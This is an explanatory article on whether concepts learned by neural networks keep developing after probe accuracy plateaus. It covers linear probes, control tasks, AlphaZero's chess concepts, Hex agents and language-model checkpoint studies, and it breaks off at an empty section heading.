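# Do a neural network's learned concepts keep developing after they plateau in training?

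## What does it mean for a learned concept to plateau?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm then changes each weight slightly so that the output would have been a little better. Nobody writes into the network what a plural noun is, or a threatened queen in chess, but researchers can often recover such properties from the numbers inside a trained network. In this field, a concept is a property of the input that people can define and label. Researchers track how well each concept can be recovered as training proceeds, and they usually find a curve that climbs early and then stays nearly level, or plateaus, for most of the run. A plateau may mean that the network has finished learning the concept, but the measuring tool or the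 training procedure can produce the same shape.

### Layers, checkpoints and training length

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and computes a new list, which is the input's representation at that layer. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The main body of its network has 20 layers, each of which represents a chess position as 16,384 numbers.

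Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the network processes one batch of examples and updates its weights once. The training length is the total number of examples processed. AlphaZero trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 4.1 billion positions. For language models, the unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training length includes repeated data, so ten passes over a million sentences count the same as one pass over ten million. A careful description therefore also gives the number of passes.

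The training software periodically saves a copy of the network, called a checkpoint. AlphaZero's saved one every 1,000 steps. Researchers can feed the same inputs to checkpoints from many stages of training and compare the representations.

### How a linear probe works

The standard tool for that comparison is the linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced it and compared it to a thermometer, because it takes a reading at one place in the network without affecting the network.

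The researcher freezes a checkpoint, runs labelled inputs through it and records the representation z at one layer. The probe multiplies each number in z by its own weight, then sums the products and adds a constant b, which gives w·z + b, where w is the list of weights. For a graded concept, this sum is the prediction. For a yes/no concept, another function converts the sum into a probability. The researcher fits the probe by finding the w and b that bring its predictions closest to the labels, then scores it on inputs that weren't used for fitting. The researcher repeats this with a new probe for each additional layer or checkpoint.

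For graded concepts, McGrath and colleagues fitted each probe on 100,000 chess positions and tested it on another 30,000. They also penalised large weights in the probe, which drives most of its 16,384 weights to zero and makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the sample. Because the positions and the procedure stayed the same across checkpoints, they could attribute any change in score to the network.

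For yes/no concepts, a probe's score is its accuracy, usually on a set with as many yes cases as no cases, so that blind guessing gets 50%. For graded concepts, the score is r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average). Suppose three positions have true values 0, 2 and 4, and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average, 2, every time gives 8, so r² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. A linear probe's score, on either scale, is the concept's decodability.

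Decodability measures how easily a probe can use the information in a layer more than how much information the layer contains. A layer only transforms what it receives, so it cannot contain more information about the input than the input did. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person could not quickly recognize the lion from it. Training rearranges information into a form that a simple probe can use, but some of it is usable before training. In their test on handwritten digits, layers with random, untrained weights already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe curve therefore needs a measurement from before training, since its starting point may be well above chance.

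### A small example on two time axes

In an invented example, we probe a language model at five checkpoints for the yes/no concept "this noun is plural", using a balanced test set, and get these scores.

| Training step | Accuracy | Gain since last checkpoint | Gain per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | – | – |
| 4,000 | 74% | 14 points | 4.7 |
| 16,000 | 90% | 16 points | 1.3 |
| 64,000 | 93% | 3 points | 0.06 |
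| 256,000 | 94% | 1 point | 0.005 |

On a linear time axis, the first three checkpoints fall in the leftmost sixteenth of the chart, so the curve seems to rise almost vertically and then stay flat for most of the chart. On a logarithmic axis, every quadrupling of training takes up the same width, so the rise fills the left half and the flat stretch only the right half. Changing the axis also moves the steepest part of the curve from the first interval between checkpoints to the second.

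Many studies of language models measure training time on a logarithmic scale. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probes the openly available Pythia models at 19 checkpoints between step 1 and step 143,000, with the step count roughly doubling each time. It defines the moment of fastest improvement as the point where the gain per unit of log time is largest. A concept that gains two points each time the step count quadruples appears to improve steadily on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it appears to have plateaued.

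A "plateau" is a stretch of training over which a measured score hardly changes, so a claim that a concept has plateaued is incomplete unless it specifies the stretch and how much change it allows. Whether a small change is detectable also depends on the size of the test set. With 1,000 test inputs, chance alone moves a score of 93% by about 0.8 points either way, enough to hide the last gain in the table. With 30,000 inputs, chance moves the score by about 0.15 points, and that gain would be visible.

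A plateau is a flattening of one score. A stable solution is broader. It is a way of doing the task that keeps both the training loss (the network's average error on its own training task) and held-out performance nearly constant as training continues. A model's plural-noun score may plateau while the model still gets better at predicting text. Even after the loss settles, the model's representations may still change.

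### When the probe does the learning

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised. In the plural example, the probe could store a label for each word, such as "plural" for "cats" and "not plural" for "table", and score well on any representation that reveals which word is present.

As a check, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, and trained a second probe to predict these labels from the same representations. The labels have no linguistic content, so the second probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the random labels.

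They tested probes on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe's higher score on the random tags, the control task, shows that it can memorise more, which is the main argument for keeping probes linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives the same formula for selectivity.

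Selectivity can also reveal differences that a flat accuracy curve hides. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained stand-in built on the same trained word vectors. The linear probe scored 96.3% on the stand-in and 96.6% on the trained layer, a difference that would look flat on a chart, but selectivity was 20.6 for the stand-in and 31.4 for the trained layer. In the plural example, if the control scores at the last three checkpoints were 70%, 65% and 60%, selectivity would rise from 20 to 28 to 34 while raw accuracy gained four points. Wang and colleagues plot selectivity for this reason.

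Any probe does better on the control task when the representation makes word identity easy to read, but this method attributes success on random labels to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

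Chess positions have no equivalent of a word that recurs with a fixed label, so McGrath and colleagues used other controls. They trained some probes on the raw board encoding and others to predict a random number attached to each position.

### Decodability against use

Even a selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, much as they did when the training data mixed tenses. A good part of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When networks started with random vectors instead, probes recovered tense with only 60 to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

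Removal experiments test more directly whether a network uses a concept. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their surroundings. They fitted a probe, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's representation, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information, which a probe could identify with 92% accuracy, cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to about 90%. A probe could also identify where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word prediction at 94%. That deletion took place late in the network, however, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries.

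In chess, playing strength gives an outside measure of a concept's importance. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, retrained the neural network of the chess program Stockfish several times, each time leaving out all positions that showed one concept. Probes detected "only one side has a pair of bishops" and "only one side has a pair of knights" almost equally well, but leaving out the bishop-pair positions lowered the program's Elo rating by 21.7 points, compared with 10.0 for the knight-pair positions.

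Decodability and use can also differ in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image networks that count objects, found that parts of the middle layers influence the answer even though a probe reads the count from them poorly. It also found the reverse in the last layer, where the count was easy to read from places that no longer affected the answer. A flat decodability curve is therefore compatible with either growing or declining use of a concept.

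A falling probe score also doesn't prove that a network has lost a concept. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and rebuild the position from them. During training, a linear probe's score for detecting "White has a queen" from the 32 numbers rose and then fell. The rebuilt position still showed the queen, so the numbers must still have contained that information, and a small neural-network probe continued to find it.

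### Five readings of a flat curve

Researchers can take a plateau in decodability in at least five ways.

1. The concept is finished. The network represents it as well as the task requires, and further training leaves it alone.
2. The probe is at its ceiling. Its score is close to the maximum, or a linear model can extract nothing more from a representation that is still developing.
3. The network is learning things that are not on the researchers' list. Probes cover only concepts that someone has defined in advance.
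4. A change in the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, has slowed all learning. The usual change is a cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. AlphaZero's curves, for instance, level off near step 128,000, and its learning rate had dropped tenfold at step 100,000.
5. The average hides progress on rare cases. If 1% of the test inputs are of a rare kind, going from 20% to 90% correct on them lifts the overall score by 0.7 points.

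Several of these can be true at once. A learning-rate cut may come when the network has nearly finished learning a common concept but is still improving on rare instances of it and learning something else that people have no name for.

The possible explanations for a plateau predict different results. If the network has finished learning the concept, better probes will find no more of it in late checkpoints than in earlier ones. If the probe is at its ceiling, a more flexible probe may keep improving, or a harsher test will show change. One such test measures the critical noise, which is the amount of random noise added to a representation at which the probe's accuracy collapses. If the network is learning concepts that aren't on the researchers' list, its play should improve or its loss should fall while every listed concept stays flat. If a learning-rate cut has slowed the optimiser, unrelated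 concepts should flatten at about the same step, and a later cut should move that step later. If the network is still improving on rare cases, the progress should show up once researchers score those cases separately. This usually requires a test set collected for the purpose, because a random set of 30,000 inputs holds only about 300 examples of a case that occurs 1% of the time, enough to detect a large jump but too few to follow a slow climb.

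## What happened to chess concepts as AlphaZero trained?

AlphaZero never saw a human game of chess, yet many of the human chess concepts that McGrath and colleagues looked for became much easier to read from its network during training. For a wide range of these concepts, the improvement stopped after about an eighth of the run, leaving a plateau for the remaining 870,000 steps. Other measurements of AlphaZero and related game-playing networks help narrow down the cause of this plateau.

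### How AlphaZero learns and how the probes test it

AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move, and a value, which predicts the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search then tries out sequences of moves, using both outputs to choose which ones to follow further. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these trials before each move. The search usually finds a better move than the policy alone, so training pushes the policy towards the search's choices and the value towards the actual result. Every 1,000 training steps, a newer copy of the network takes over generating games. The training data therefore change as the network improves, and they contain only positions that its own play reaches.

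For the probes, McGrath and colleagues used positions from human games and had computer programs label them. Ninety-three of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with a formula written by people. The formula estimates who is ahead by adding up terms such as material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility (how many squares the pieces attack), king safety, threats and space. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They probed every layer at many checkpoints to map where in the network and when in training each concept became readable.

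### An early rise and a long plateau

Early in training, a probe could barely predict Stockfish's total score. Its r² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. From step 64,000 onwards, it was above 0.75 after ten layers of the network, and it levelled off at step 128,000. The r² for many other concepts began to rise near step 32,000. This timeline shows how the network's play changed in the same period.

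| Training step | Share of the run | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–30,000 | 1–3% | The value output comes to depend on material |
| After 16,000 | 1.6% | Decodability of Stockfish's total score starts its main rise |
| 25,000–60,000 | 2.5–6% | Standard openings replace nearly random first moves |
| About 32,000 | 3% | Many other concepts start to rise |
| 64,000 | 6% | r² for the total score is above 0.75 after ten layers |
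| 100,000 | 10% | The learning rate drops tenfold |
| 128,000 | 13% | The total score and many other concepts level off |
| 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000 | 30%, 50% and 70% | The learning rate drops tenfold each time |

Some concepts had flat curves for other reasons. A probe could count each side's pieces from the raw board, so the piece-count score was high before training began. Several pawn concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as their own bishop, scored poorly throughout training. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty on large probe weights partly explains these low scores, because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to track them.

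The researchers repeated the probing on a second run that started from different random weights, and the concepts developed in much the same way. Opening choices varied more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies on the third move. Of four fully trained networks, two gave about a 90% probability to a knight move (the Berlin defence), while the other two gave almost as high a probability to a pawn move. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally, so training need not settle on the same one each time.

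### What kept changing after the rise

The clearest late change in the probe scores was for imbalance, a Stockfish term that compares the two sides' combinations of pieces and, for example, gives a bonus for having both bishops. After 100,000 steps, its r² fell in the later layers. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for the difference in material also peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Early layers may compute these quantities for later layers to use and then discard, or later layers may keep them in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. In either case, a researcher who probed only the last layer would underestimate how much information about material the network computes.

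To find which concepts the value output followed, McGrath and colleagues predicted it at each checkpoint from six Stockfish terms. They used the formula tanh(w·c + b), where c is the list of concept scores, w holds one weight per concept, b is a constant and tanh keeps the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). They put all six terms on the same scale, so a larger weight means that the value follows that concept more closely. Material began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. Since 32,000 steps is only 3% of the run, king safety and mobility emerged during the early rise, although the paper's summary describes them as emerging "relatively late". Space emerged late in training, with a comparatively small weight. When the researchers predicted the value from differences in piece counts alone, the worth of each piece settled after 128,000 steps near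 the figures taught to beginners (about three pawns for a knight and nine for a queen).

Opening play kept changing for much longer. At first, the policy treated all 20 possible first moves alike. Moving the king's pawn two squares, historically the most common first move, became a main choice within about 10,000 steps. The network's choice of openings then shifted gradually over hundreds of thousands of steps, well into the probe plateau. These shifts are only weak evidence of further learning because, as the Ruy Lopez shows, a network can switch between equally good replies without understanding the game any better.

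Games between checkpoints give a better measure of progress. The researchers played the version from step 128,000 against the one from step 64,000, with 1,000 games from sharp, tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones. The later version was stronger by about 152 Elo points in the tactical games and 123 in the quiet ones. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, studied 100 of these games before he saw any of the measurements. He thought the later version was much better at judging which attacks on a king would succeed. A probe could already predict Stockfish's total with an r² above 0.75 at step 64,000, so AlphaZero became much stronger after the probe scored well. The matches stop at step 128,000, where the plateau begins, so they cannot show whether play improved during it.

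### Did the learning rate cause the plateau?

The learning rate started at 0.2, and each of the four cuts in the timeline divided it by ten. Multiplying each rate by the number of steps it applied to gives a rough measure of how much the network could change: 20,000 for the first 100,000 steps, 4,000 for the next 200,000, and then 400, 40 and 6. By this measure, 82% of the total came in the first tenth of training and less than 2% in the last 700,000 steps. The measure is crude because the size of an update also depends on the error that the network is correcting. Still, it suggests that a flat curve over a million steps is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the network could change only slowly for most of those steps.

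A wide range of unrelated concepts levelled off around step 128,000, as we would expect if a cut in the learning rate caused the plateau, but the timing is too coarse to prove it. McGrath and colleagues date the concepts only to successive doublings (16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps), so the curves may have bent at any time between steps 64,000 and 128,000, before or after the cut. The second run, a repeat from a different random start, doesn't settle the question either. If the learning rate was cut at the same step in both runs, their curves would flatten together whether or not the concepts had finished developing.

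The researchers examined only the settings that had produced the strongest player, so the learning-rate explanation remains untested. A direct test would delay the first learning-rate cut, for example to step 200,000, and check whether the concepts level off later. The slow changes in the openings show that the cuts did not completely stop the network from changing.

### How good could the probe's score get?

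An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's score unexplained. Some of that gap may come from the probe. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen with a signal at the queen's square. A probe that must keep most of its weights at zero will detect the signal only on the squares where queens are most often in danger. Its score would then be less than perfect even if the network had finished learning the concept.

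The labels, which are Stockfish's scores, are another source of error. At the end of training, the researchers looked at the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, the worst 0.05% of the test positions. In twelve of these, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore an imminent capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The network's representations of these positions also lay close together, so the errors were not random.

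In such positions, more training would not bring the probe closer to Stockfish's score, and might take it further away, because the network's evaluation differs from the label for good reason. But twelve positions out of 30,000 account for very little of the missing quarter, and the researchers call the case exceptional. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from such differences, from the probe's limits or from unfinished learning.

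### Concepts that were not on the list

McGrath and colleagues also looked for concepts that no one had named in advance, by breaking down the trained network's activity into 36 recurring patterns per layer without using labels. Some were easy to recognise, such as a map of the squares the opponent's pieces could reach, but the researchers could not explain most of those in the later layers. They analysed only the fully trained network this way, so the patterns could have formed at any point in training.

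Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a large gap at this level of play, and kept only the positions where the two preferred different moves. Under the standard Elo formula, the stronger version should average about 0.61 points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5 (the paper gives 0.68).

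For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They assumed that a concept explained the choice and corresponded to a direction in the network's representation. To find that direction, they looked for a list of weights v that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every move, where z⁺ is the representation along the chosen line and z⁻ the representation along a rejected one. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total weight. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

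With thousands of numbers per position, this method can find a direction that fits one position but no others. The researchers therefore kept a concept only if another network could learn it. For the student network, they used the latest earlier checkpoint that chose the same move as the final AlphaZero in fewer than 20% of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. For the remaining concepts, students trained on the relevant positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

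The surviving concepts are good evidence that AlphaZero's play continued to change in systematic ways that a list of human concepts could miss. They don't show how common such changes are, because the method was designed to find them and discarded nearly everything else. They also don't show that the changes happened during the plateau in the probe curves, because the Elo gap between the two versions doesn't establish when in training the changes occurred. Researchers could test this by running the original probes on both versions and checking whether the scores for the human concepts matched while the moves differed.

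Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four chess grandmasters. Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper reports scores as percentages, each based on a small number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
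|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters' comments give a better idea of what the concepts were like. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. The advance weakens Black's position just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. Strong players know the provocation and the sacrifice separately, but using one to prepare the other was unusual.

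### The same questions in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) is a similar study from about the same time, of a much smaller AlphaZero-style network that played Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. The concepts were nine patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. In the simplest, the bridge, a player's two pieces have two empty cells between them, so if the opponent fills one, the player can connect through the other.

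Lovering and colleagues probed about 20 checkpoints and also tested whether the network could use each concept. They built boards on which the agent would win if it made the moves the pattern called for, and would lose otherwise. With search, the agent began to pass these tests about halfway through training. Its policy began to pass them later, and probe scores also started to improve later than the agent's play. This order fits how AlphaZero learns, because the search can find a winning move before the network represents the reason for it, and training then makes the network imitate the search. But the order depends partly on how improvement is defined. They counted a 5% rise over the starting level as the first improvement, which may be harder to reach on a probe than on a playing test.

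The Hex network's play and probe scores both settled only near the end of training, so there was no long plateau like the one in chess. An early rise followed by a long plateau is therefore not a general feature of AlphaZero's method. It may depend on the game, the network's size, or the length and schedule of the run.

The network also failed to master a Hex concept that people find easy, the dead cell. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result no matter who fills it, so playing there wastes a move. At the end of training, the network still filled dead cells in about 25% of the tests. The training objective rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a player who is certain to win can waste a move and still get the full reward. Lovering and colleagues suggest this as a reason the network kept filling dead cells. If they are right, the network had learned the concept about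 as well as the objective required, and longer training would probably not close the gap.

### Does stronger play leave human concepts behind?

A network that came closer to perfect play might become harder to describe in human terms, as endgame databases suggest. These databases contain the best move for every position with only a few pieces, which computers found by working through all the possibilities. Some of these moves fit human ideas such as trapping the king, but others have no explanation except that they win. Even for concepts that people can name, the probes fall well short of a perfect score, so something else could drive many of the network's choices.

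This objection applies to a stronger claim than McGrath and colleagues make. They wanted to know whether a network trained without human games contains human concepts at all, since searching for detailed explanations would be pointless if it didn't. They say their results are far from a complete understanding of AlphaZero, and do not claim that the concepts they found cause its moves.

The decodability of human concepts mostly stayed level as AlphaZero's chess training continued, whereas it should have fallen if AlphaZero were outgrowing them. The main exception was imbalance, which became less decodable, but only in the later layers. AlphaZero's piece values also moved towards the human ones. The concepts found in the later search built on familiar ones too. Schut and colleagues found that the concept behind the bishop puzzle was closely related to the ordinary concepts of space and recapture.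 They think AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies to a position, because it never learned rules of thumb such as bringing the king to safety early.

A more recent result seems to favour the objection. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and secure squares for knights. Linear probes were 70–85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 (guessing would get 50%). They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

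This decline runs from one layer to the next in a single finished network, so it does not show that human concepts fade during training. Earlier checkpoints might have had the same decline, or even lower scores in the deep layers. The choice of concepts also matters, because all six concern long-term strategy. In Hex, patterns that mattered for long-term plans were also easiest to read in the middle layers, while patterns that decided the game immediately were clearest in the last layers. In AlphaZero, the score for an immediate threat of checkmate rose all the way through the network. The late layers may therefore concentrate on the next move, which human players also think about.

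The probes may also have had too few examples. The test suite had 100 positions per concept, while each representation contained 1,024 numbers. On ordinary chess positions, a simple linear probe reached 71–82%, but a small neural network that received much more of the same layer's activity reached only 57–67%. With enough data, the second probe should have done at least as well. Lomasov and colleagues' test would have to follow the same layers through many checkpoints, with far more labelled positions, to show whether stronger networks move away from human concepts.

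## Does a flat probe curve mean that the representation has stopped changing?

AlphaZero's plateau is hard to explain because few measurements cover the late part of its training. Language models are easier to study because some developers publish checkpoints from the whole run, and researchers have used these to look for changes that probe accuracy cannot show. Two studies from 2026 report such changes, but in one, most of the late change disappears after a correction. The other measures how strongly the training loss pushes on a concept, and that push can stay strong without the concept improving.

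### Grammar comes early and facts come later

The first studies of this kind asked when a model learns different sorts of knowledge. Saphra and Lopez (2019) found that an LSTM, an older type of language model, encoded syntax early in training. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) then tested a much wider range of knowledge. They trained their own copy of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights that learns by filling in hidden words, and saved about 62 checkpoints over a million steps. Over those steps, the model went through 46 billion tokens of text almost three times.

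Linear probes for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, reached 97% of their best average score within the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of the run to reach 97% of its best score, and it never learned most of the reasoning tasks. The loss in a pilot run began to level off at about 50,000 steps, so some factual knowledge was still improving after ten times as many steps.

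A probe can also improve considerably after reaching a threshold of 97% of its best score. If its best score is 96%, it passes the threshold at about 93%, and its error rate can still fall from about 7% to 4%.

Whether a kind of knowledge seems to plateau also depends on the tests. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) found that factual knowledge did not generally improve during training. Liu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the choice of questions, because the earlier study used part of one set of facts on which performance levels off quickly, while performance on other sets keeps improving. They also trained 14 of their checkpoints further on standard language tasks. Performance on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, kept improving until later in pretraining than any of the probed knowledge did. They concluded that the model was still learning something useful that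 their probes did not cover.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, probed 360 checkpoints of Amber, a model with 7 billion weights, for five concepts related to trustworthiness. After the early part of training, linear probes on the middle layers could already separate the examples.

### Moral words before moral meaning

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for changes in the representation after probe accuracy levels off. The study used 37 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart, of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and about a billion weights. The last checkpoint, at step 36,000, had processed about 76 billion tokens, only 3.5% as many as the roughly 2.2 trillion that the finished model processed.

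Each probe had to tell apart the two sentences of a pair, using each sentence's average word representation. The table gives the first checkpoint at which the score, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 70%. It also gives the accuracy of a simple classifier based only on which words a sentence contains, with no language model.

| Concept | Example of a contrast | Words alone | First step at 70% | Score at step 36,000 |
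|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context | lied to "protect" or "humiliate" her brother | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The concepts are in the same order in the third and fourth columns. The probe succeeds earlier on concepts that are easier to identify from the words alone. The early onset for moral words shows that by step 1,000 the model has begun to separate words like "betray" from words like "greet". Reblitz-Richardson therefore does not treat it as evidence that the model understands morality by then.

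The order of the last two concepts is also uncertain. The score for moral meaning is an average over four random splits of the data into training and test pairs. It reached 70% at step 4,000 in two splits and at step 7,000 in the other two. The onset of syntax, which was tested on only one split, falls between those steps. In this study, syntax means telling a well-formed sentence from a faulty one. Wang and colleagues tested a different grammatical concept and found that a probe for parts of speech in Pythia-410M improved fastest near step 500. The two studies use different models and definitions of onset, but grammatical concepts need not emerge at the same time.

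The moral-word probe soon had little room left to improve. Its accuracy was 59% before training, 73% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000, and it stayed near 95% until step 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson also split the moral pairs into six themes, such as fairness and loyalty. For each theme, the probe on the best layer classified all 16 test sentences correctly at some checkpoint by step 3,000. Once a probe classifies every test sentence correctly, its accuracy cannot show any further improvement.

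### How to measure critical noise

Adding random noise can reveal differences between two representations that both give a probe 95% accuracy. The moral and neutral sentences may lie far apart in one but only just fall on the correct sides of the probe's boundary in the other. Noise will push many more sentences across the boundary in the second case. It also does less harm when a representation encodes the concept along many directions, because the errors partly cancel out.

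Reblitz-Richardson fits a probe to the clean representations of one layer and keeps that probe fixed. The next step is to add a random number to every number in each test representation. These random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means more noise. The researcher repeats the test at increasing noise levels and records the critical noise σ*:

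σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100} at which accuracy falls below 60%

If accuracy never falls below 60%, the layer gets the maximum value of 100. If accuracy is below 60% even without noise, the layer gets 0.1, so some of the early rise in critical noise only reflects the probe first reaching 60% accuracy. These are the averages over all 16 layers for moral words.

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise |
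|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 94% | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 95% | 4.7 |

While accuracy stayed flat, critical noise fell to about a quarter of its value at step 4,000. Taken at face value, this drop means that the model's representation of moral words became much more fragile during the plateau.

### Why the size of the activations misleads

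The noise in this test has a fixed size, but the numbers in a representation, called activations, can be large or small. Suppose a probe with its boundary at 0 reads a single activation, which is +1 for every moral sentence and −1 for every neutral one. Noise with σ = 1 pushes about 16% of the sentences across the boundary, so accuracy falls from 100% to 84%.

Now suppose all the activations shrink to a tenth of their original size, so that moral sentences give +0.1 and neutral ones −0.1. Without noise, the probe still scores 100%, and the gap between the two groups is as large as before relative to the size of the activations. But noise with σ = 1 is now ten times as large as the activations, and accuracy falls to 54%. If the noise could take any level instead of only those on a fixed list, the critical noise would be about 4 before the shrinkage and 0.4 after it. It shrinks in proportion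 to the activations because accuracy depends on their distance to the boundary divided by σ.

In OLMo-2 1B, the typical size of an activation rises from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1 in the late ones. Reblitz-Richardson measured this size as the root mean square (the square root of the average squared activation). Noise with σ = 1 is therefore about eight times the typical activation in an early layer but about equal to that in a late one. Without an adjustment for activation size, late layers withstood up to 15 times as much noise as early layers.

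To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson divided the activations at each layer and checkpoint by their root mean square, refitted the probes and repeated the noise test. The gap between late and early layers shrank to a factor of about two. The remaining gap may not be a real difference in robustness either, because the correction equalises the overall size of the activations but not their spread across directions.

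The correction also removed the late decline. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the raw critical noise for moral words fell from 18.3 to 4.7, while the scaled value rose from 13.8 to 15.0. That rise means little because the test allows only seven noise levels, and a single layer moving from 10 to 30 would raise the 16-layer average by 1.25. For moral meaning in context, the raw value fell from 6.6 to 1.8, while the scaled value rose from 4.1 to 5.9. Reblitz-Richardson calls this flat as well, and two layers moving up by one level could produce nearly all of it.

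Most of the apparent late development therefore disappears when the noise is scaled to the size of the activations. The most likely reason for the raw decline is that the activations shrank during training. Shrinking changes the representation, but it doesn't show that the model got better or worse at separating moral from neutral sentences.

The result also conflicts with the paper's advice to use the raw measure when comparing the same layer at different checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson describes size as a problem only when comparing different layers, but the raw decline across checkpoints also disappeared after scaling, so comparisons over time need the correction too. In a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, raw critical noise rose from 5.3 at step 353,000 to 6.2 at about step 1.4 million, the opposite of the trend in the smaller model. Reblitz-Richardson did not rescale these figures, so they may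 also reflect the size of the activations.

The representation could still be changing even when the scaled curve is flat. The researcher fits a new probe at every checkpoint, so if the direction that separates moral from neutral sentences rotated during training, each new probe would fit the new direction. Accuracy and scaled critical noise could then both stay constant. To detect a rotation, researchers could test the probe from step 4,000 on the representations from step 36,000. They could also measure the angle between the probes' directions at different checkpoints, as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did in 2023.

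### Equal accuracy with different robustness

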